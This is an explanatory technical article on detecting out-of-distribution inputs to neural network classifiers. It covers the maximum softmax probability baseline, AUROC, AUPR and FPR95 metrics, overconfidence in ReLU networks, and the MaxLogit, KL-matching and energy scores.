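# Detecting inputs unlike the training data: from the softmax confidence baseline to Outlier Exposure

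## What counts as an input unlike the training data, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike its training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", and may give that label a high probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple way to detect such inputs and a standard way to test it. Much of the later work builds on that paper, and a good deal of it is by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley.

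*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Dietterich (2021), describes a classifier from a project on the health of streams. It sorted photographs of freshwater insects into 54 classes with about 90% accuracy. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a field sample may also contain pebbles, leaves and rubbish. A rough estimate in 2011 put the error rate for telling the 54 known classes from new ones at 20%. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first dealing with the unknown classes.

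### From raw scores to an alarm

An image classifier of the kind discussed here ends by computing one raw score per class, the logit. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as class probabilities. If the logit for class *k* is *z_k*, the softmax gives

*p_k* = exp(*z_k*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*)

where the sum runs over all the classes. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities come out at about 84%, 11% and 4%. Logits of 1, −1 and −2 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the gaps between logits matter. And since the probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, none is left over for "something else".

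A detector adds that missing option from outside the classifier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detection methods, defines a detector by a score and a threshold. The detector computes a number *S(x)* for the input *x* and flags the input if *S(x)* is at least the threshold λ. Otherwise, the classifier's answer stands. One simple score is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which takes the probability of the top class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and reverses its sign so that low confidence gives a high anomaly score. Nearly all the research concerns the choice of score or ways of training the network so that the score works better. Whoever deploys the system sets the threshold, weighing missed anomalies against false alarms.

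### Unlike in what way?

"Distribution" here means the source of the training data, which covers all the inputs that the same process might have produced and the probability of each. A new input from that source, such as a new photo of a cat for the cat-and-dog classifier, is in-distribution even though the network has never seen it. An input from a different source, such as the airplane, is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in the earlier literature and supplied one. Roughly, a second distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none.

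A "different source" can still mean two quite different things. Under a semantic shift, classes appear that were absent from training, as with the airplane. Under a covariate shift the appearance changes and the correct label does not: a blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that under a semantic shift the classifier has no hope of a correct answer. On the blurred dog it does have one, and most users would rather it got the dog right than raised an alarm. So most tests ask a detector to flag new classes only, although on a strict reading of "different source" the blurred dog is OOD as well. (A harder kind of test, full-spectrum detection, includes such altered images among the normal inputs.)

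Covariate and semantic shifts are hard to separate in real data. A covariate shift changes *P(X)*, the distribution of inputs, but not *P(Y|X)*, the distribution of labels given an input. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines a semantic shift as a change in *P(Y|X)* with *P(X)* fixed. But pictures of a new class also change the distribution of inputs, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) allows the inputs and the labels to shift together. Wang and colleagues observe that both shifts occur at once in a common test, which gives photographs of places to a classifier of objects. A good result on that test doesn't show whether the detector is responding to the unfamiliar classes or only to a different style of photograph.

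Researchers also grade semantic shifts by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a fox would for the cat-and-dog classifier, while far-OOD inputs, such as a close-up of a brick wall, plainly do not. With few classes, researchers can grade by image content. With a thousand varied classes, this becomes ambiguous, so Zhang and colleagues sorted their test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. In that setting, "near" means "hard for current methods", so the finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD inputs is partly a result of how the test sets were sorted.

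### Older relatives of the problem

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in outliers to a 1969 definition of them as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample", and notes that "markedly" still has to be defined. In its account, anomaly detection works without class labels, on training data that may already contain a few anomalies. Novelty detection, or one-class detection, starts from clean examples of a single normal class. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both start with a classifier of several classes, which must still classify familiar inputs while the detector identifies unfamiliar ones.

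The last two differ mainly in how researchers test them, which Dietterich illustrates with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The usual OOD test trains a classifier on MNIST and then mixes in pictures from another collection, such as the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. The open-set test trains on the digits 1 to 5 and then presents all ten. Zhang and colleagues think the two fields pursue the same goal under different names, and that this does both some harm. Dietterich agrees that the goal is shared but thinks the OOD test is easier and less realistic. Two collections differ in overall image statistics, which gives the detector extra clues, and a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive a picture of a shirt. He allows for exceptions, since cameras and lighting do change. His objection applies to most of the results in this line of research, because they come from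 OOD tests.

The word "anomaly" has no settled meaning either. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reserves "anomaly detection" for covariate shifts and "OOD detection" for semantic ones. The Berkeley papers use "anomaly" more loosely, for any input the detector should flag, and almost interchangeably with "OOD input". One example is the title of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which trained detectors on a separate collection of outliers.

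### The image collections

A handful of public image sets recur in almost every experiment.

| Image set | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 images of the same size in 100 other classes |
| SVHN | Colour images of house numbers, also 32 by 32 pixels, sorted by digit |
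| ImageNet | In the usual version, about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes; a larger version has about 22,000 classes |
| Places365 | About 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 categories |
| Textures | Images of surface patterns, such as stripes |

Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the classifier's training data. In the Outlier Exposure experiments, SVHN is the normal data for one classifier and a source of anomalies for another. Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because both datasets contain objects photographed in much the same way. They count SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far-OOD.

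Labeling test inputs as "unknown" is reliable only when their classes are clearly distinct from the training classes. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has trucks and automobiles but no pickups. It is reasonable for a CIFAR-10 classifier to label a pickup as a truck, yet the test counts the pickup as an input the detector should flag. Test images can also belong to classes the classifier was trained on, which is why Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from Places365.

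### Three measures, one of them with two meanings

Accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector. If one input in a hundred is an anomaly, a detector that never flags an input is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted two measures that summarise performance over all thresholds.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal input. For example, if two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.5, and three normal inputs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rule of thumb, which they called debatable,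 that rates anything above 90% as excellent and 60% to 70% as poor.

Unlike AUROC, AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common anomalies are. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of anomalies caught. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the test. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, guessing would have scored 67% with the scenes as the class to detect. The Outlier Exposure tests used one anomaly for every five normal inputs, so guessing would score about 17%. An AUPR of 60% would therefore be worse than chance in the first setting and more than three times chance in the second.

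The third measure, FPR95, uses a single threshold, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich set so that the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags at that threshold, so lower is better. In his slides, Dietterich calls false alarms at a fixed detection rate the measure most relevant to AI safety, since it requires the detector to miss few anomalies.

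Other authors use the same name for a different measure. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the *normal* inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used this version, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. Zhang and colleagues, like the Outlier Exposure paper, treat OOD inputs as the class to detect. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that authors cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation.

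Swapping which group counts as positive can change FPR95 a great deal. Suppose a detector scores 90% of anomalies higher than any normal input, while the other 10% get scores just like those of normal inputs. To catch 95% of all anomalies, it must catch half of that 10%, which means flagging half of the normal inputs too, so its FPR95 is 50% by the Outlier Exposure definition. Li and colleagues' definition instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs. The detector then also accepts 95% of the anomalies that score like normal inputs, or 9.5% of all anomalies, so its FPR95 is 9.5%. Its AUROC is 95% either way, because AUROC does not depend on which group counts as positive.

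Both versions of FPR95 are valid. The Outlier Exposure version measures how often a detector flags normal inputs when it catches 95% of anomalies, but setting its threshold requires anomalies like those the detector will face, which a deployed system seldom has. An operator can set the threshold in Li and colleagues' version because it requires only normal inputs, which are usually available. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if the 95% refers to the same group in both.

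### When anomalies are rare

A detector with a good FPR95 can still raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of a system's 100,000 inputs are anomalies, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5% raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, which adds 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real.

The Outlier Exposure tests use 500 normal inputs for every 100 anomalies. On that mix, the same detector raises 95 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about 79% of its alarms are real. Its AUROC and FPR95 are unchanged. For even half of the alarms to be real in the first setting, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

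The usefulness of the first setting depends on what each alarm triggers. If an alarm sends the image to a human reviewer, the detector cuts the number of images to review from 100,000 to 5,090 and misses five anomalies, which may be a good tradeoff. If an alarm makes a car brake hard, 4,995 needless stops would probably lead the operator to raise the threshold or switch the detector off.

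## How can a classifier's own confidence reveal an unfamiliar input?

The detection score that takes the least extra computation is one the classifier has already produced, such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Using MSP requires no retraining or examples of anomalies, so anyone with a working classifier can add it in a line or two of code.

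Hendrycks and Gimpel released the first version of the paper in October 2016 and published the final one in 2017 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The final version lists Hendrycks at the University of California, Berkeley, but according to a footnote, Hendrycks did the work at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, where Gimpel was based.

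The paper uses the MSP for two tasks. One is to catch misclassified inputs, such as a photograph of a cat that a cat-and-dog classifier labels "dog". The other is to catch OOD inputs, such as the airplane. Hendrycks and Gimpel hypothesized that the top probability tends to be lower for both kinds of input than for inputs the classifier gets right.

### The score on three classes

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 148.4/152.1, or about 0.98. A second image has logits of 2, 1.5 and 1. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7, so the MSP is 7.4/14.6, or about 0.51. A detector that flags every image with an MSP below 0.7 would accept the first image and flag the second. With three classes, the MSP cannot fall below one third, its value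 when all the logits are equal.

The second image might show an unknown object, or it might be a poor photograph of a known one. The MSP does not distinguish between these cases. Li and colleagues later centered their criticism of the field on this difference between doubt about the label and unfamiliarity. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the full set of class probabilities is from an even split, and its results were close to the MSP's.

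### A poor probability but a useful ranking

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it overstates the chance that the classifier's answer is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of MNIST's handwritten digits. The mean MSP on the noise was 91%, although there was no digit to recognise. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

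The MSP can rank inputs well even when its values mean little on their own, so an operator cannot choose a threshold by intuition. If the mean on noise images is 91%, more than four fifths of them must have a top probability of at least 50%, and a threshold of 50% would miss them. The operator has to look at the scores of real digits first and set the threshold just below most of those scores.

Hendrycks and Gimpel blamed the inflated values on the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small changes in a logit into large changes in probability. In the second example above, raising the top logit from 2 to 4 lifts its probability from 51% to 88%.

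Language models' probabilities can also be wrong in value but useful for ranking answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, illustrate this with a hypothetical model whose top probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The model is badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often it is right, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. They tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found the probabilities consistently overconfident. For the ten most accurate models, the MSP still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and phrasing. The average AUROC was 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, and 52% for Falcon 7B, the least accurate. More accurate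 models ranked their answers better but were not better calibrated. Because these tests concern wrong answers to ordinary questions, they support using the MSP to detect errors but leave open whether it can detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Vision, text and speech

The baseline detected errors well across quite different tasks. In the first version of the paper, the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 98% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on CIFAR-100. It was 82% for a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. These figures overstate how useful the baseline would be in practice. On CIFAR-10, only 5.8% of the answers were wrong, and the AUPR with errors as the class to detect was 46%. That is about eight times what guessing would achieve, but an operator who wanted to catch most of the errors would still have to check many correct answers.

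The results on OOD inputs varied more.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (the SUN collection) | 95% |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Letters in many typefaces (notMNIST) | 85% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | 95% |
| 15 internet discussion groups | 5 other groups | 75% |
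| Newswire text | Tweets | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 61% |
| Recorded speech (TIMIT) | The same kind of speech with airport noise | 99% |
| Recorded speech (TIMIT) | Chinese speech | 85% |

The weblog result is close to guessing, but the test is odd. The network labelled each word's part of speech, and the detector had to decide word by word whether the text came from a newswire. Blogs use much the same words as newswires, in the same grammatical roles. The network's top probability averaged 93% on the blog words, and Hendrycks and Gimpel marked these examples as unusually close to the training data. Users probably wouldn't want an alarm for a word that the network is likely to label correctly.

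The poor result on the discussion groups is harder to excuse. The detector scored only 75% when it had to detect posts from the same collection on subjects the classifier had never learned, which is a fair model of a deployed classifier encountering a new topic. It did much better on the same kind of test with news stories, so the difficulty depends heavily on which subjects the researchers hold out.

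Speech required a change to the score because the recogniser outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most moments, whatever the recording contains. The probabilities separated normal from abnormal recordings well only after Hendrycks and Gimpel left the blank's logit out of the softmax. Background noise also more than doubled the recogniser's errors and lowered its confidence, which helps to explain the AUROCs of 98% to 100% on noisy speech.

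### Checking the input against a reconstruction

A classifier can be confident even when its input is abnormal. To catch these inputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel built a second detector, the abnormality module. They first trained a classifier together with a decoder, an extra branch that tries to rebuild the input from the network's internal representation. They then froze both and trained a few more layers to tell clean training examples from deliberately damaged ones, using the squared differences between each input and its reconstruction. These differences are useful because a decoder trained on normal inputs should rebuild abnormal ones badly.

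The speech experiments used a different kind of network that copes well with noise. Its error rate was about 30% on both clean and noisy recordings, so the noise hardly affected its answers. This made the MSP less effective at detecting abnormal speech. Its AUROC averaged 80% over nine kinds, compared with 97% for the abnormality module. With restaurant noise in the background, the MSP scored 68% and the module 95%. On Chinese speech, the scores were 79% and 90%. On MNIST, the module raised the average from 93% to 100% and separated digits from typeface letters almost perfectly.

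The module had an advantage in this comparison because it had seen damaged inputs during training and the baseline had not. In the speech tests, the module trained on artificial hiss and rumble but was tested on different sounds, and it detected airport noise, train noise and a foreign language as unfamiliar. But on MNIST it trained on blurred, rotated and noisy digits, and two of the five test sets were pure noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported no such comparison on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so it was unclear whether reconstruction would work as well on colour photographs.

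### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

The exponential explains how the softmax magnifies gaps between logits, but not why an unfamiliar input should produce large gaps in the first place. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network such inputs always exist. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network simply multiplies the input by a matrix and adds constants. The possible inputs therefore fall into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are

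*f(x)* = *Vx* + *a*

where the matrix *V* has one row *v_k* for each class, and *a* holds the constants.

Multiplying an input *x* by an ever larger number α moves it outwards in a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, the logit of class *k* is α(*v_k · x*) + *a_k*, and the gap between the top class and any other grows linearly with α. The softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top probability approaches 100%. For example, if the constants *a_k* are zero, logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 become 20, 15 and 10 when α is 10, and the top probability rises from 51% to 99.3%.

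The proof covers networks that use ReLUs or similar piecewise-linear units with the usual fully connected, convolutional, residual and pooling layers. It assumes that no two classes have identical rows in *V*, a condition Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a trained network. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that inputs can grow without limit. It does not strictly cover Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier, because that network used the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

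In practice, the theorem's most important condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply to valid images. To test how much protection this range gives, Hein and colleagues followed the theorem's construction and scaled up random noise until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then pushed the pixel values back into the permitted range, and on every dataset at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%.

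Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, does not help, because a large enough α still produces high confidence. Hein and colleagues instead trained the network on batches that were half noise images and penalised high confidence on the noise. The stronger version, called ACET, first used an optimiser to alter each noise image, within a set limit, to make the network as confident as possible, and then applied the penalty to the altered image.

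ACET hardly changed classification accuracy, but its effect on detection depended on the test. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised the AUROC against house numbers (SVHN) from 85% to 98%. Against noise that an attacker had tuned for high confidence, the ordinary network's AUROC was only 3.5%, because it was more confident about that noise than about nearly all real photographs. ACET raised this to 99.9%. Against CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, the AUROC stayed at 85%. The theorem still applied to ACET, and noise that was scaled up enough still produced 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed to reach that confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but did not rise for those trained on CIFAR-100.

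A different repair leaves the training alone. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single values of the last layer's weights with a bell-shaped distribution over possible values, and averaged the predictions. For two classes, the averaged logit is approximately

*z* = *μ·φ* / √(1 + (π/8) *φᵀΣφ*)

where *φ* is the input to the last layer, *μ* the mean of the weights and *Σ* their covariance, a measure of how uncertain they are. When *φ* grows, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so *z* levels off and the confidence stays below a limit short of 100%. The classifier's choice between the two classes does not change. The limit may still be high, however, and greater uncertainty in the weights lowers confidence on normal inputs too. Kristiadi and colleagues proved the result only for two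 classes, though their experiments with more classes pointed the same way.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, try to explain why the MSP works despite this. They argue that scaled-up inputs are a poor guide to a classifier's confidence on ordinary pictures. A deep network learns features that separate its training classes. An unfamiliar picture usually has few of those features, or has them in strange combinations, so the signals reaching the last layer are weaker and the logits lie closer together. To test this, they showed a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns that got the highest confidence looked roughly like digits.

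Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contribute to the score's failures. Across five small image collections, each used in turn as the training data, a close relative of the MSP had an average AUROC of 88.4%. They then fitted a density model, which estimates how common a pattern is, to the same last-layer signals and reached 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar inputs that land in regions of high confidence and normal inputs that are truly ambiguous. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to a perfect 100%, to overlap, where the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same last-layer signals.

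That last figure is whatever the density model did not account for, so a better model might reduce it. The balance also varied by dataset, with overlap dominating for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the first cause dominating for the simpler MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Still, if overlap is the main problem with natural images, no formula applied to the last layer can fix it, and the network has to learn different features.

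### What the field kept, and what it came to dispute

Salehi and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with a practical way to test it. Earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers often relied on poor or private data. Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets, so any group could repeat the tests, and supplied a score for others to beat, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *VOLTA* (2026), a study of confidence in deep networks, still calls the MSP the simplest and most widely used baseline.

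Using one dataset as normal and another as OOD was convenient, but it became the most disputed part of the protocol. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) makes the same objection as Dietterich, that image statistics alone can reveal which images are OOD, at least when the outliers are noise, scenes or house numbers. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that such tests can require a detector to separate the dogs in CIFAR from the dogs in ImageNet. It regroups the images by content, and the performance of existing methods falls sharply. Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests with held-out news subjects and discussion groups avoid much of this problem, but later image research mostly continued to use separate datasets.

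The OOD task was also easier because the normal group, by the paper's definition, contained only inputs that the classifier got right. Another sentence in the paper mentions "all test set examples", but the reported proportions fit the definition. In the first version, the CIFAR-100 classifier got a quarter of its 10,000 test images wrong, and normal images made up 43% of the test against noise. That matches about 7,500 correctly classified images and 10,000 noise images; including all the test images would have made the share 50%. The excluded images are the ones most likely to have a low MSP, and many of them would set off alarms in practice.

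Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend the same exclusion when the aim is to study new classes alone, but they object to separating the two tasks. Most papers on OOD detection state the goal of preventing a classifier's unnoticed mistakes, then test whether a detector can tell two datasets apart. That test rewards a detector for accepting a normal image even if the classifier has mislabelled it.

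Testing only on errors is also flawed, because a method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect and so score better. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized part of this problem and advised researchers to report accuracy alongside detection scores. Jaeger and colleagues instead propose a single measure, the error rate among the inputs that the detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. The best method can also depend on the task. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the MSP was the best of the scores tested for catching misclassified inputs, but not for detecting OOD inputs.

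Jaeger and colleagues also found that many comparisons may have accidentally understated the baseline's performance. Computers usually store these probabilities in a 32-bit format, which cannot represent numbers extremely close to 1. Once the top logit leads the others by about 17, the MSP rounds to exactly 1, so the detector cannot rank an image with a lead of 18 against one with a lead of 25. This rounding had little effect on older convolutional networks. But with a vision transformer, a newer and more confident type of network, the AUROC for catching errors on CIFAR-10 was 86% in the 32-bit format and 95% in a 64-bit one.

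## Why does the softmax score weaken with many classes, and which scores improve on it?

A classifier with many similar classes often divides its probability among them, so a clear photograph of a familiar object can get a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argue that this makes the MSP a poor detector for large classifiers. CIFAR-10's ten classes are mostly easy to tell apart, but ImageNet has a thousand, including many breeds of dog. Given a photograph of a sled dog, a network may split nearly all its probability between husky and malamute. The MSP is then low, and the detector wrongly flags the photograph as unlike the training data.

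Their remedy, MaxLogit, skips the softmax and uses the largest logit as its measure of familiarity. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives the dog photograph a logit of 10 for husky, 10 for malamute and 0 for everything else. Since exp(10) is about 22,026, the MSP is 22,026/(2 × 22,026 + 998), or about 0.49. An unfamiliar object gets a logit of 7 for one class and 0 for the other 999. Since exp(7) is about 1,097, its MSP is 1,097/(1,097 + 999), or about 0.52. The MSP therefore ranks the unfamiliar object as more familiar than the dog. MaxLogit ranks them correctly, because it scores the dog at 10 and the unfamiliar object at 7.

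MSP works less well in large classifiers because they are more likely to have two or more classes that fit the same image. The hundreds of irrelevant classes do not cause the mistake in this example, since with only ten classes, the same logits would give the dog an MSP of 0.50 and the unfamiliar object 0.99, which is worse.

### How much MaxLogit gains

Hendrycks and colleagues tested both scores on standard networks trained on ImageNet and the scene photographs of Places365. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of unfamiliar input.

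| Unfamiliar inputs | ImageNet: MSP | ImageNet: MaxLogit | Places365: MSP | Places365: MaxLogit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Noise with only extreme pixel values | 89% | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 80% | 79% | 72% | 98% |
| Textures | 80% | 87% | 65% | 79% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 75% | 77% | – | – |
| Scenes (Places365) | 79% | 83% | – | – |
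| Scenes of other kinds (Places69) | – | – | 61% | 64% |
| Reported mean | 85.2% | 87.2% | 76.0% | 85.8% |

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, MaxLogit raised the mean only from 90.08% to 90.22%, so researchers working with small datasets had little reason to notice it.

More than half of the large gain on Places365 comes from the blobs. On unfamiliar scenes, the most realistic test for a scene classifier, MaxLogit gained three points, but its FPR95 was slightly worse, at 89% against 88% for MSP. The reported gain on ImageNet is probably too small, because the six MSP results average about 83.8%, not the reported 85.2%. The benefit does not simply grow with the number of classes, since the gain was larger on Places365, which has 365 classes, than on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

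For a stricter test, Hendrycks and colleagues collected more than 700,000 photographs of 1,316 species from the wildlife site iNaturalist, all outside the classes of the larger version of ImageNet. With a convolutional network trained on a cleaned copy of that version, MaxLogit raised the mean AUROC from the MSP's 54.6% to 63.2%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. The MSP fell below 50% on six of the ten groups of species, so it usually gave an unfamiliar amphibian, for instance, a higher score than a normal image. Although MaxLogit was better overall, it reached only 50% on mammals, and with two other types of network it did slightly worse than the MSP on that group.

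### Photographs with several labels

The softmax fits even less well when an image can have several correct labels. A multi-label classifier usually passes each logit through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), so "person" and "dog" can both have a probability near 100%. Applying a softmax to these logits instead would give each label about 50%, so the prediction would look uncertain even though the classifier is confident in both labels.

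Hendrycks and colleagues trained such classifiers on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two sets of everyday photographs that often contain several objects. They used 20 other classes as anomalies, including dolphins, croissants and bamboo. On PASCAL VOC, MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 90.9%, against 74.2% for the MSP and 68.4% for the local outlier factor, an older method that compares how crowded the data are around an input and around its neighbours. On COCO, the AUROCs were 90.3%, 70.7% and 70.2%, respectively. MaxLogit also had a lower FPR95 than the MSP on PASCAL VOC, at 35.6% against 82.3%. The MSP did poorly there even though PASCAL VOC has only 20 classes, which supports the view that competition between plausible labels weakens it.

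However, MaxLogit uses only the strongest label. If a photograph shows a person beside an unknown animal, a high logit for "person" may hide the animal. A driving system would need a separate score for each part of the scene, and the same paper also tests such scores. Basart (2021), a co-author of that paper, reports in the doctoral thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to carry over to the multi-label setting.

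### Comparing an output with typical outputs

Hendrycks and colleagues checked their explanation with a second score, KL matching, which makes allowance for the usual confusion between classes. It starts by running the classifier on a set of normal images. For each class *k*, it averages the probabilities over all the images that the classifier assigns to *k*, which gives a template *d_k*. No correct labels are necessary. The anomaly score of a new image with probabilities *p* is its distance from the nearest template:

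*S(x)* = min_k Σ_j *p_j* log(*p_j* / *d_k,j*)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose there are three classes, husky, malamute and teapot, with templates of (0.55, 0.43, 0.02), (0.43, 0.55, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.02, 0.96). An image whose probability is split evenly between husky and malamute has a score of 0.03, because that split is typical. An even split between husky and teapot has a score of 1.28, although the MSP is 0.5 in both cases.

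KL matching and MaxLogit performed similarly, with mean AUROCs of 88.7% and 87.2% on ImageNet and 85.8% each on Places365. KL matching's lead on ImageNet depends on the artificial blobs, where it scored 99% and MaxLogit 79%. Because MaxLogit does about as well without a set of extra images, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended it as the new baseline. Basart's thesis describes a similar "Typicality Score", which beat the baseline in every task except marking individual pixels.

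### How MSP, MaxLogit and energy are related

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits without normalising them. The energy of an input is

*E(x)* = −*T* log Σ_j exp(*z_j*/*T*)

where the temperature *T* is normally 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so a detector flags those with high energy.

Taking the logarithm of the MSP connects the three scores. At a temperature of 1,

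log MSP = max_k *z_k* − log Σ_j exp(*z_j*) = MaxLogit + *E(x)*

and therefore −*E(x)* = MaxLogit − log MSP. With *K* classes the MSP lies between 1/*K* and 1, so the negative energy exceeds MaxLogit by somewhere between 0 and log *K*. When one class dominates, the two are nearly equal. In the earlier example the dog has a negative energy of 10.7 and the unfamiliar object 7.6, close to their largest logits of 10 and 7. The second plausible breed, which halves the dog's MSP, slightly raises its negative energy.

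Liu and colleagues illustrate the information that the softmax discards by comparing one CIFAR-10 image with one image of a house number. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave the two images almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, energy cut the average share of anomalies accepted across six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on house numbers and textures. So energy's advantage on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the threshold.

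Liu and colleagues also argue for energy on theoretical grounds. Training lowers it on normal data, so low energy should indicate a probable input. This argument is incomplete because the standard training loss alone does not determine the overall level of the logits, which MaxLogit and energy both rely on. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the class probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The result of Hein and colleagues on inputs scaled up without limit also applies to both scores. If the largest logit grows along with the input, both scores make the input look more and more familiar.

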